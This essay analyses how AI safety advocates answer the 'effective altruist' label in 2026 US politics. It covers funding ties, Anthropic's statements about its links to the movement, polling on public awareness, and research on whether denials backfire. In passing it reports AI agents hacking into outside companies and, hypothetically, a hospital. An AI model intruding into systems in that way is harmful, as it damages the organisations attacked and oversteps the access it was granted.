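# How AI safety advocates answer the "effective altruist" label

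## How "effective altruist" became a charge in AI politics

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It dates to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they think most effective. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem about how many lives each dollar saves. Through the 2010s the movement spread in universities, philanthropy and online communities, with malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare among its main causes. In American politics, opponents of AI regulation now use "effective altruist" as a charge against supporters of regulation, whether or not those supporters belong to the movement.

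Part of the movement came to AI through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority. Longtermists argue that if people who will live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, and there could be vastly more of them, then even a small cut in the chance of human extinction is worth more than almost anything else a donor could fund. They looked for threats on that scale and settled on pandemics, nuclear war and AI that escapes human control. But AI is only one of the movement's causes, and an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities may have no view on it.

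### The documented ties

Money is the clearest tie between effective altruism and AI safety. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has funded AI safety work for years and reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping what she calls the "AI doom" ecosystem, names three other large donors: Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX. She puts the combined total at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Her total includes money for studying the risk as well as reducing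 it, so it is a poor measure of lobbying spending.

The movement is also tied to AI companies and Washington through the people who work there. Many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do enormous good and enormous harm. Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though the siblings who run the company, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, don't identify as effective altruists. The best-known case in Washington is Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the government. Matheny has longstanding ties to the movement, and until the end of 2023 he sat on the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

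Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, traces the now-influential form of AI-risk thinking to debates among academics and people on the internet, which took shape mainly among effective altruists and in the overlapping Rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clear reasoning. An AI safety advocate who has never donated through an EA charity may therefore still use arguments that effective altruists developed.

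### How the name became a liability

None of this was much of a political problem before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had been the movement's leading public figure and had said he would give his fortune away to protect humanity from existential risk. A court later convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from customers and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Critics could now cite him when they wanted to suggest that EA's talk of saving humanity was a cover for something else.

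A year later OpenAI's non-profit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job within days. A VentureBeat reporter noted in early 2024 that the board's non-employee members all had EA connections. Those connections don't establish a motive, and the board said it fired Altman because he had not been candid with it. But after the episode, people in the industry could say that effective altruists had nearly wrecked a leading AI company.

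Around the same time, Brendan Bordelon of Politico was reporting on EA money and people in Washington policy circles. He wrote that "a small army of adherents" was dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI, and quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the EA-linked funders "an epic infiltration". Members of Congress raised concerns about a possible AI research partnership between RAND and a federal standards agency.

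Matheny's own words later helped the critics. George Magazine's *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a repost of a Fox News report from September 2025, quotes Matheny telling an EA forum in 2017 that there was "low-hanging fruit" in government posts that "we should be picking as effective altruists", and that even fairly junior positions could "wield incredible influence". The speech makes it hard to argue that effective altruists ended up in Washington by chance, though many movements encourage their members to go into government and there is nothing improper in doing so.

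### From Sacks to the Pentagon

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar at the time, made the accusation in a post on X. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", "doomer" being a hostile term for someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe. He said EA billionaires had spent $1 billion, Weiss-Blatt's figure, to manufacture the fear. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll doesn't show what caused the gap, and two countries with different governments, labour markets and media could differ that much without any donor's help. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, made a better objection to Roytburg, which was that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers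 the billionaires talk about.

By May 2026 journalists were applying the label even to Trump supporters. Humans First, a group fronted by longtime Trump supporter Amy Kremer, had published a letter calling for careful regulation of AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer could be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched.

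The administration took up the theme in earnest in September 2026, after two bad weeks for the industry. Jacob Coxon, a software engineer, had resigned from Anthropic and warned on a media tour that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) recounts that two safety researchers then announced they had left Google DeepMind. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all called for slower development after AI agents hacked into outside companies.

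The response came quickly. On 14 September The Free Press published an essay against EA by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir. The same day, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), a hostile account of the movement from the left, calls the Pentagon's post "seemingly unprompted". That seems wrong, because the resignations and the calls for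 a slowdown came just before it. Forlini argues, more persuasively, that opponents of regulation were trying to discredit a wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

The following week, a memo on EA began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author is a Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". In a passage on "the Anthropic knot", the adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei as builders of the network and mentioned Daniela's husband, who once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried, and listed abortion, veganism and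 civil rights for "digital minds" without tying any of the three directly to Dario Amodei.

It is hard to say how much the memo achieved. It did not prevent Trump from having a private dinner with Amodei only days later (CBS News, *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Shortly before that dinner, Amodei's opponents were circulating a second document, of unclear origin, which Curi reviewed in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (2026). The complaints Curi relays are about loyalty and do not mention effective altruism: "deep Democratic ties", a record of attacking Trump, and a falling-out with the Pentagon. Some of the hostility to Anthropic is therefore ordinary partisanship, which no statement about effective altruism will remove.

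### Four accusations under one name

People who use the label make at least four different accusations, often at once, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

The memo's main charge is **strange values**, and Sankar gives it a philosophical basis. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, asks why, in a truly universal moral frame, one country or species should take precedence over others, or our own children over the countless generations after them. This is an unkind but recognisable description of where EA reasoning can lead. Some effective altruists do argue for the welfare of shrimp, and some have advocated open borders. A 2024 survey by the movement's own online forum found that 70% of members lean left. But critics are wrong to attribute all of these views to everyone who worries about AI. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticises a similar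 move by the philosopher Émile Torres, who groups EA with several futurist creeds under one acronym. It argues that it is not uncommon for someone to accept the case for worrying about advanced AI and reject the neighbouring beliefs. An advocate facing this charge has to show what they personally believe, or that the bill in question does not depend on those beliefs, as a rule requiring companies to report serious accidents does not.

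**Hidden money.** Sankar calls EA the "unseen force" behind the AI safety debate and compares its adherents to Lenin's vanguard, a small cadre claiming the right to steer everyone else. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Weiss-Blatt's version is more careful and more damaging: the ecosystem looks like a grassroots movement, she argues, and is really a top-down one. Her map does include hundreds of separate entities, from university labs to blogs, and similar language among them is not proof of coordination. But who paid whom is a question of fact, so this is the accusation that disclosure can actually settle. (Open Philanthropy's reply to Sacks, that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work", does not settle it.)

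The charge of commercial self-interest comes from several directions, and the critics who make it disagree with one another. A columnist for Townhall, a conservative site, accuses EA's billionaires of trying to "divert the largesse of AI into their already flush bank accounts" while propping up Anthropic's products. From the other side, Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its stock-market listing will send "billions and billions of dollars" to the movement. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that EA has grown too close to the AI companies and that other people should lead the resistance. If Torres and Williams are right, Sacks's picture of a movement scheming to strangle the industry needs substantial revision. The charge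 is still awkward for advocates, because anyone who holds Anthropic shares, or lives on grants from people who do, gains when the company does well, whether or not they call themselves an effective altruist.

**Exaggerated fear.** Trump's "hoax" is the crude version of this accusation. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, made a narrower claim to VentureBeat in early 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than today's. He said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, do not pose an existential threat, whatever some later kind of AI might do. Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think EA has picked the wrong dangers. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need governing. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, explained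 that once the end of the world is a realistic possibility, "every other kind of risk pales into insignificance". Of the four accusations, this is the only one that bears on whether the warnings are true, and only evidence about AI can answer it.

### Is the label fair?

The best case for using the label is that it helps legislators weigh advice. Suppose a think tank, a university centre, a non-profit and a congressional fellow all tell a senator that a certain AI risk is urgent. If one foundation pays for all of them, and all four learned the subject from the same small circle, the senator has heard something closer to one opinion than four, and ought to know it. Few people would think it unfair to mention that an oil company paid for a climate study. Shared beliefs matter too, even without shared funding. How much burden to impose now to avoid a small chance of disaster later depends partly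 on how much weight future people get. A voter who gives them less weight than a longtermist does can accept every fact in the testimony and still reject the recommendation. Sankar's demand that "Americans deserve to know about it" is therefore reasonable.

But it justifies naming a person's specific tie, and it applies to everyone in the argument. Sacks has a venture capital firm, and Sankar helps run a company that sells AI software to the military. The Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit" has money in an AI company.

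The case against the label is that an argument's origin does not determine whether it is right. Adelstein told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". *red teaming existential risk from ai*, a post on the EA Forum, applies the same principle to the argument's supporters, urging readers to judge the case for catastrophe on its merits rather than defer to clever AI researchers who believe it. Advocates who use this principle to answer Sacks therefore can't rely on famous names to support their own case.

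The label is inaccurate for many of the people it is applied to. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department whose company says it takes no philanthropic money, told VentureBeat that officials there were working on AI risks "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington". Altman, whom a board with EA connections fired in 2023, was among those calling for a slowdown in September 2026. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and very few of them can be effective altruists.

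## Who recognises the label, and how to tell whether a reply worked

An advocate whom opponents call an effective altruist first has to find out who in the audience knows what the term means. Most American voters don't, but many of the people who write AI bills, pay for campaigns or report on them probably do. A reply that suits these people can have no effect on voters, or can introduce them to a charge they had never heard.

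### How many Americans know the name

The best figures come from Pulse, a survey of American adults about charity and the causes it supports. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (2025), by Jamie Elsey and David Moss, reports on about 5,600 people who answered between February and April 2025. Both work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has done commissioned work for Open Philanthropy and other EA groups. They weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, sex, income, race, education, region and party.

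Respondents picked the terms they had heard of from a list. About 12% picked effective altruism, but 8% picked "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up, so many of the 12% were probably just recognising two ordinary English words. To find out who knew the term, Rethink Priorities asked people who said they had at least a basic understanding of it to explain it in their own words. Fewer than 1% of adults gave an explanation that clearly referred to a core idea, such as doing the most good through charity or careers, or to a person or scandal linked to the movement. Definitions copied from the internet didn't count. Under a looser standard that accepted vaguer answers, the figure was 1–2%.

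Related names were no better known. About 5% said they had heard of longtermism, fewer than claimed to have heard of the invented term, and 4% knew of Open Philanthropy. But 20% knew of Sam Bankman-Fried, so an opponent who wants to reach ordinary voters is better off talking about him than about the movement.

Among the few who did know EA, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% negative. These shares are rough, since 1–2% of 5,600 people is only about 56 to 112 respondents. FTX seems to explain part of the hostility. Under the stricter standard, people who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from those who hadn't. In the survey's first wave, Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, which covered 4,890 adults in mid-2024, nine respondents mentioned FTX when explaining what EA was. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of everyone who did.

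The 2025 survey also gave a short description of EA to people who had never heard of it. Of these, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. The description was favourable, covering evidence and cost-effective charities without mentioning Bankman-Fried. Even so, fewer Republicans than Democrats responded positively (50% against 67%), and approval had fallen slightly since 2024, most of all among Republicans, older people and those with less formal education. The right was therefore already less receptive to EA well before the administration began using the label.

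All of this predates the September 2026 campaign against EA, and nobody appears to have published a new measure of awareness since. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) comes closest, citing The Economist for the claim that EA has majority support among people familiar with its tenets. That fits the Pulse results, but Peter Singer is not neutral, as the philosopher whose work helped inspire the movement, and a majority of those who know EA could still be a very small number of people. Awareness has probably risen, since cabinet officials have attacked the movement by name and The Economist has put it on its cover.

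### How the name compares with others

Rethink Priorities has also tested whether advocates would do better under a different name. Open Philanthropy covered the part of the budget that smaller donors had not, according to the project's Manifund fundraising page, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*. The team had run its first studies by August 2024.

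In one of them, Rethink Priorities showed about 1,200 British adults a set of names with short descriptions and asked how much they liked each on a seven-point scale. "AI safety" scored 6.00, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95, "effective giving" 5.65 and "longtermism" 4.75. "Effective altruism" scored about the same as "effective giving", a little below the top two. On these scores, the EA name is a mild handicap, while "longtermism" is a serious one. Rethink Priorities also estimated that 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism and 61% would rate it above effective giving, where 50% would mean no difference.

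A second study split about 2,100 Americans into three groups, who saw the names alone, the descriptions alone, or both together. Longtermism did badly in all three. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well even without a description. Most names, including "effective altruism", scored lower alone than with a description. This apparently reflected confusion more than dislike, since more people chose a neutral answer when they didn't know what the words meant.

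The remaining study surveyed about 1,400 Americans on causes, each described in either a moderate or a more provocative way. Two of the movement's newer causes, the welfare of invertebrates and the welfare of possible digital minds, polled poorly under both descriptions. The White House memo's complaints about shrimp and "digital minds" were therefore about the parts of EA that the public likes least, though more people had no opinion on these causes than on any of the others.

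The results were hard to guess. The team opened betting markets on six of its comparisons, and the favourite lost in four. Bettors gave "effective altruism" a 67% chance of beating "global catastrophic risk reduction" in Britain, and "effective giving" a 72% chance of beating "AI safety".

The researchers warn against relying heavily on these pilots, which could detect only fairly large differences. A bigger problem for an advocate under attack is that respondents saw each name in a neutral or flattering setting, and nobody told them that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline". So although the studies show that people slightly prefer the phrase "AI safety" to "effective altruism", they don't measure how much support an AI safety bill loses when an opponent ties it to effective altruists.

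### How many voters the name alone could move

The Pulse figures allow a rough upper limit on the share of adults the name by itself could put off. If it puts off only people who know what EA is and dislike it, the limit is the share of adults who know what EA is multiplied by the share of that group who dislike it.

| Assumption | Know EA | Of those, dislike it | Most the name could move |
|---|---|---|---|
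| Tested awareness, lower figures | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Tested awareness, higher figures | 2% | 28% | 0.56% |
| Everyone who claimed to know it | 12% | 28% | 3.4% |
| Hypothetical tenfold rise in tested awareness | 20% | 28% | 5.6% |

The second row, 560 people in every 100,000, is the most sensible reading of the 2025 data. The true number would be smaller, because some of those people already oppose AI regulation and others will vote on grocery prices whatever they think of effective altruism. Still, half a percentage point can decide a very close race.

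There are two reasons not to rely on the low figure for long. First, anyone who learned of EA in September 2026 may well have heard of it from a critic, so the share who dislike it could have risen along with awareness. Second, opponents seldom use the name alone. They add that billionaires are paying or that Bankman-Fried was involved, and a voter can object to either without having heard of effective altruism. An advocate addressing the general public should therefore respond to those claims ("here is who funds us") and leave the name out, since an advertisement denying the label would first have to explain it to about 98% of its audience.

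### The people who do recognise it

Awareness in the Pulse survey rose with education and income and was highest between the ages of 25 and 45. Among people who had been to university, those from a group of elite institutions were more likely to know of EA. Congressional aides, technology reporters and political donors come disproportionately from these groups. The survey didn't sample them separately, but it is safe to infer that their awareness is greater too. The first Pulse report predicted the same for young people working in Silicon Valley.

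The label also circulates directly among insiders. The memo that Curi and Caputo obtained was meant for people inside the White House. A negative impression matters more there because each reader has more power. If a committee favours a bill eleven to ten, one supporter who decides that the witnesses for it are all fronts for the same foundation can defeat the bill, whatever the other 99% of the country thinks. An aide who reaches the same conclusion can stop returning calls, and a reporter can write "EA-backed" in front of a group's name for years.

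Insiders are also better placed to check an answer. A voter at a town hall will rarely look up a non-profit's grants, but a legislative aide can do it in a few minutes, and an opposing lobbyist will readily help. A reply to insiders has to be specific enough to look up, because a blunt denial that might satisfy voters could do lasting damage with legislators and their staff if the grant records contradict it.

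### Why the Politico poll doesn't show a backfire

The Politico poll doesn't support the idea that the attacks on EA have helped the cause they were meant to hurt, though some people think they have. Forlini cites the poll, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and notes that "anti-AI sentiment seems to have *grown*" since the administration began its campaign. If the attacks had helped, advocates could stop worrying about the label.

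The polling firm Public First ran the survey online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity and 46% called the risk large or moderate, which together make the 63%. Another 15% saw a small risk, 7% saw none, and the rest couldn't say. Respondents also favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI over continuing it, by 48% to 31%. They split more evenly on whether to let other countries get ahead for the sake of safety, with 43% willing to accept that and 37% preferring to take the risk.

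The most obvious difficulty is that polling started a day before the campaign took off and ended a day after, so few respondents can have seen much of it. The Pentagon's post, Sankar's essay and Trump's "hoax" remark all came on 14 September, and Scribner described EA as a target of senior officials "this week" on the 15th. There is also no earlier poll result for the same question to compare against.

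Respondents had other reasons to worry that week. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which Sacks suggested was "orchestrated", had set off a new push for AI reform. Two Anthropic employees had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at 10%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the poll as following such warnings. Those warnings are a simpler explanation for the 63% than a reaction against a Pentagon tweet.

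Worry had also been growing for years, but only among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Any poll from the autumn of 2026 would reflect that earlier rise. Advocates should be more worried by the gap than pleased by any backfire, because an issue that already divides left from right is easier to tie to a movement that leans left.

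Other polls don't help, because they ask different questions. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This doesn't show a ten-point rise from Politico's 63% two weeks earlier, because being concerned about a threat is different from rating it as at least moderate. Earlier in the year, Lakshya Jain of The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was *likely*. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% said yes and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, so people who tell a pollster that AI may kill everyone may still vote on other issues.

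Researchers could test both the attack and the reply by describing the same AI bill to several randomly chosen groups. One group would hear only about the bill, another would also hear the accusation that effective altruists were behind it, and a third would hear the accusation followed by the sponsor's reply. If the second group liked the bill more than the first did, the attack would have backfired. If the third group liked it more than the second did, the reply would have worked. Each person would see only one version, because people who see all of them start comparing. Rethink Priorities was planning similar tests, which would compare AI messages with general EA ones but leave out the attack.

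### How to judge a reply

Without such experiments, the evidence on whether a reply worked comes from particular cases, and four tests help in reading them.

A reply has to hold up when checked against grant databases, tax filings, campaign-finance reports and the speaker's past statements. Matheny's remarks about government jobs were eight years old when they resurfaced. Outright falsehood is fairly rare, and evasion is more common. A reply is evasive if it answers an easier accusation than the one made, or if it leaves out a fact that would change the listener's mind. If a reporter asks who pays for a think tank and its director replies that she has never considered herself an effective altruist, her answer may be true, but she hasn't said who pays. An evasive reply may still win a vote, but it shouldn't count as a success, because the omitted fact can come out before the next vote.

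The second test is whether neutral reporters and uncommitted lawmakers stop repeating the charge. Sacks and Sankar will go on using it whatever anyone says, so their behaviour doesn't show whether a reply worked. Reporters can also repeat a charge without accepting it. International Business Times' *Trump Allies Are Targeting Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Over AI 'Doomerism'* (2026) avoids endorsing it by referring to Amodei's "perceived connections" to EA. The summary of the story by Gold does the same with the word "casting", but then defines effective altruists as people "who focus on reducing harm from the tech". That definition leaves out EA's work on malaria and farm animals, so a neutral outlet has half accepted the idea that EA and AI safety are the same thing. If a group replies and then hears no more about the charge, the reply may not be the reason, because reporters lose interest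 in most accusations after a few weeks. That group needs comparing with one that was attacked and said nothing.

Votes and other outcomes matter most to advocates and are the hardest to trace to a reply. A bill can pass because its sponsor answered the label well, because the governor wanted it, or because an AI agent hacked a hospital the week before. The strongest evidence would be a lawmaker who gave the EA connection as a reason for voting no, heard the reply, and then voted yes. Failing that, comparing similar bills whose sponsors answered differently helps. An election result is weaker evidence because it has many causes.

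The advocate's reason for taking a step also matters. A legislator may write a child-safety bill because parents have been calling the office, and a charity may look for new donors because relying on one is dangerous. Neither is a reply to the label, even if it makes the label less effective, and neither deserves to be called a disguise. Timing and documents from before the attack usually help to establish the reason. One early question on the fundraising page for the naming experiments was whether advocates should "stop promoting 'effective altruism'" in favour of other brands or individual causes. One commenter wondered whether others had already done such work in private, because people might see it as "inauthentic to be focus grouping your message". The project began well before the 2026 campaign, and the researchers published the results and say that advocates should not "disguise their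 true beliefs", though a critic could still quote the fundraising page and the comment as proof of a plan to hide. A group that drops "longtermism" because audiences dislike the word is not being evasive, provided it still gives a straight answer when someone asks about its ties to the movement.

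## Denying, qualifying or admitting a tie to effective altruism

When a reporter asks an AI safety advocate "are you an effective altruist?", the advocate can deny any tie, claim some shared ideas without belonging, explain a disagreement with the movement, or say yes. The question is hard to answer because effective altruism has no membership list. Some people have signed its giving pledge, worked for its charities or married one of its founders but have never called themselves effective altruists. They can truthfully answer "no" and still give the reporter a false idea of how close they are to the movement.

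Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most useful case because its leaders have both denied a tie to effective altruism and claimed a partial overlap with it, and much of the record is public.

### Anthropic's answers and its record

Wired asked Anthropic about its ties to effective altruism for a 2025 article. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and didn't "identify with that terminology", which struck her as "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early and helps shape Claude's character, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

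The sharpest criticism came from inside the movement. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, posted pseudonymously on the EA Forum on 30 March 2025 (burner2, 2025), set those remarks beside a list of ties. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Dario Amodei also wrote a guest post for GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the heart of the movement, and shared a house with its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, while working as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is now Daniela Amodei's husband, and Askell's former husband is William MacAskill, who co-founded EA. The trust that helps govern Anthropic then had three members. They were Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main support organisation; a former managing director at GiveWell;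 and the head of a charity that GiveWell had funded for years.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had "quietly hired" Karnofsky in January 2025 to help with safety strategy. A spokesperson confirmed the hire to Fortune after Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile. Time's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) had reported that Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in the company through FTX, and that Moskovitz and Tallinn were among its earliest backers. Time judged that Anthropic probably had stronger EA ties than rival companies, though the movement's influence seemed to be fading as the staff grew past 500.

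*Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) retells a former employee's story that suggests how strong the culture once was. He remembered an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and he couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. This is one man's memory, and the column is hostile to the movement, but the founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which few other companies' founders have done.

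The record supports some of Daniela Amodei's three remarks better than others. Only she can say whether she identifies with the term, and nothing in the record contradicts her. "Not the expert" may be modesty, but it is misleading from someone whose husband co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. A commenter on the forum also found the couple's 2017 wedding website, which described them both as excited about effective altruism. "Outdated" was wrong. The movement's institutions were still running in 2025, and eighteen months later the Pentagon was attacking it by name. Askell's answer is easier to defend as far as it concerns her, because she said nothing to disown EA personally and listed her giving pledge on her website. It is hard to accept as a description of a company whose trustees included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

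### What the company's defenders said

The forum post drew 88 comments, several of which defended Anthropic. The best defence was that the critics had confused two meanings of EA, since a person can want to do good with evidence and care, and give accordingly, without belonging to the social scene that holds EA conferences. Most of the personal ties on the list also dated from more than ten years earlier, when the movement was smaller and different. One early signatory of the pledge had since said that EA became too stupid for him. On this view, the Amodeis had gradually left the movement, as people often do, and had said so.

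Others pointed out how little evidence there was. The two women's quoted remarks came to 44 words, Wired hadn't printed its questions, and people misspeak in interviews. One article wasn't enough to support a title accusing the company of a habit. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote that the quotations were misleading in isolation, but that almost anyone looks bad once a journalist searches their past for contradictions. The employee thought Anthropic was far more influenced by EA than almost any other large company, but far less than an actual EA organisation. That seems about right and would have been a good answer to Wired.

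Companies also have a commercial defence. A firm with many Mormon employees is not necessarily a Mormon company, and its executives have good business reasons not to call it one. But nobody had asked Anthropic to call itself an EA organisation. The critics wanted it to acknowledge that EA ideas motivate many people there, which a company can do in a sentence without adopting the label.

The critics' case survives these defences because it concerns the impression left on readers, not what the two women call themselves. Burner2 said it was fine for the Amodeis not to identify with EA, but complained that a reader who knew nothing else would think Anthropic employed a few effective altruists, as any big technology company does. Burner2 added that evasiveness about something so easy to check made it harder to trust the company when the stakes were higher. That loss of trust is serious for a company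 that asks the public to believe its safety reports, and it occurred among the readers most inclined to be sympathetic.

### What flat denial achieved

Dario Amodei has gone further than his sister, insisting in press interviews that he is not a member of the movement. This is hard to dispute, since effective altruism has no formal membership. But it doesn't address his critics' harder question of how much the movement's people, money and ideas shaped his company.

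By late 2026 reporters were treating the denials as a tactic. After the White House memo named both Amodeis, Curi and Caputo introduced the company's side with the sentence "Anthropic has been working to distance itself from effective altruism", which implies that the company started close to it. In November an AFP article, published by eNCA as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), called Dario Amodei a key figure in EA's early days who "now distances himself from the movement". The next sentence was about his sister's marriage to Karnofsky. The photo caption went further and said he denied "any link". Stock wrote that he "denies current affiliation".

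These descriptions don't mean the same thing. A man who signed the pledge in its first months can plausibly deny a current affiliation, but it would be false to deny any link. Amodei may never have denied any link. A speaker doesn't control how a caption writer shortens a denial, and shorter versions tend to claim more. A reply that also states the old tie ("I signed the pledge years ago and I'm not involved now") is harder to shorten into a falsehood.

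It would be unfair to blame the denials for the attacks, because the adviser who wrote the memo was looking for material against Amodei and would gladly have quoted an admission. But the denials did not get neutral reporters to drop the charge. Each of these three articles from the autumn of 2026 mentions both the denial and the ties.

Anthropic has also tried answering critics without mentioning effective altruism. In October 2025 Dario Amodei responded to what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed a $200 million defence agreement, hires from both parties and support for Trump's AI Action Plan. To counter the suggestion that Anthropic wanted to hurt start-ups, he pointed to its support for SB 53, a California law that exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. He said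 Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. This is a good answer to the charge of commercial self-interest, because a reader can look up the threshold, but it doesn't address the charges about values and hidden money. A month later Sacks was still blaming EA billionaires for the public's fear of AI.

Flat denial works best for people whose ties to effective altruism, if a hostile researcher looked for them, would give the researcher little to publish. One example is Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official whose company says it takes no philanthropic money.

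### Whether a denial strengthens the link

Political consultants often warn that denying a charge repeats it. Psychologists have tested this, and the results are less alarming than the warning.

The classic study is *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), by Daniel Wegner, Richard Wenzlaff and colleagues. They showed people newspaper headlines about strangers and asked for their impressions of the person named. Some readers saw an accusation ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), while others saw the same claim as a question, a denial ("Bob Talbert Not Linked with Mafia") or a neutral headline. The accusation did the most harm, but the question did nearly as much, and even the denial left a somewhat worse impression than the neutral headline. A further experiment found that the newspaper's reputation mattered less for a question than for a plain accusation. These results suggest that a question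 like the one the Washington Examiner used to link Amy Kremer, the Trump supporter, to EA can hurt someone's reputation nearly as much as an accusation.

Later work suggests that the wording of a denial matters. In *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (2004), Ruth Mayo, Yaacov Schul and Eugene Burnstein gave people descriptions containing a negation and measured how quickly they judged whether various behaviours fitted. When the denied trait had a ready opposite, people seemed to store the opposite, so that "not messy" became "tidy". Otherwise, they tended to remember the trait itself with a "not" attached, and the "not" is easier to forget. "Effective altruist" has no obvious opposite, but an advocate who says "I'm a retired Air Force officer and I got into this because of drones" gives listeners something else to remember.

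Denying a charge seems unlikely to make people believe it if they had never heard it before. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested this in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), which reports three experiments with 1,718 participants in total. Some participants read corrections of false claims that were new to them, and a control group saw neither the claims nor the corrections. A week later, the people who had read the corrections did not, overall, hold stronger misconceptions than the control group.

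Negative feelings about a person can linger even after people accept that a damaging claim was false. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson had people read such a claim about a fictional politician, then showed some of them a correction. Those who saw the correction accepted that the claim was false, but they still rated the politician lower than people who had never seen the claim.

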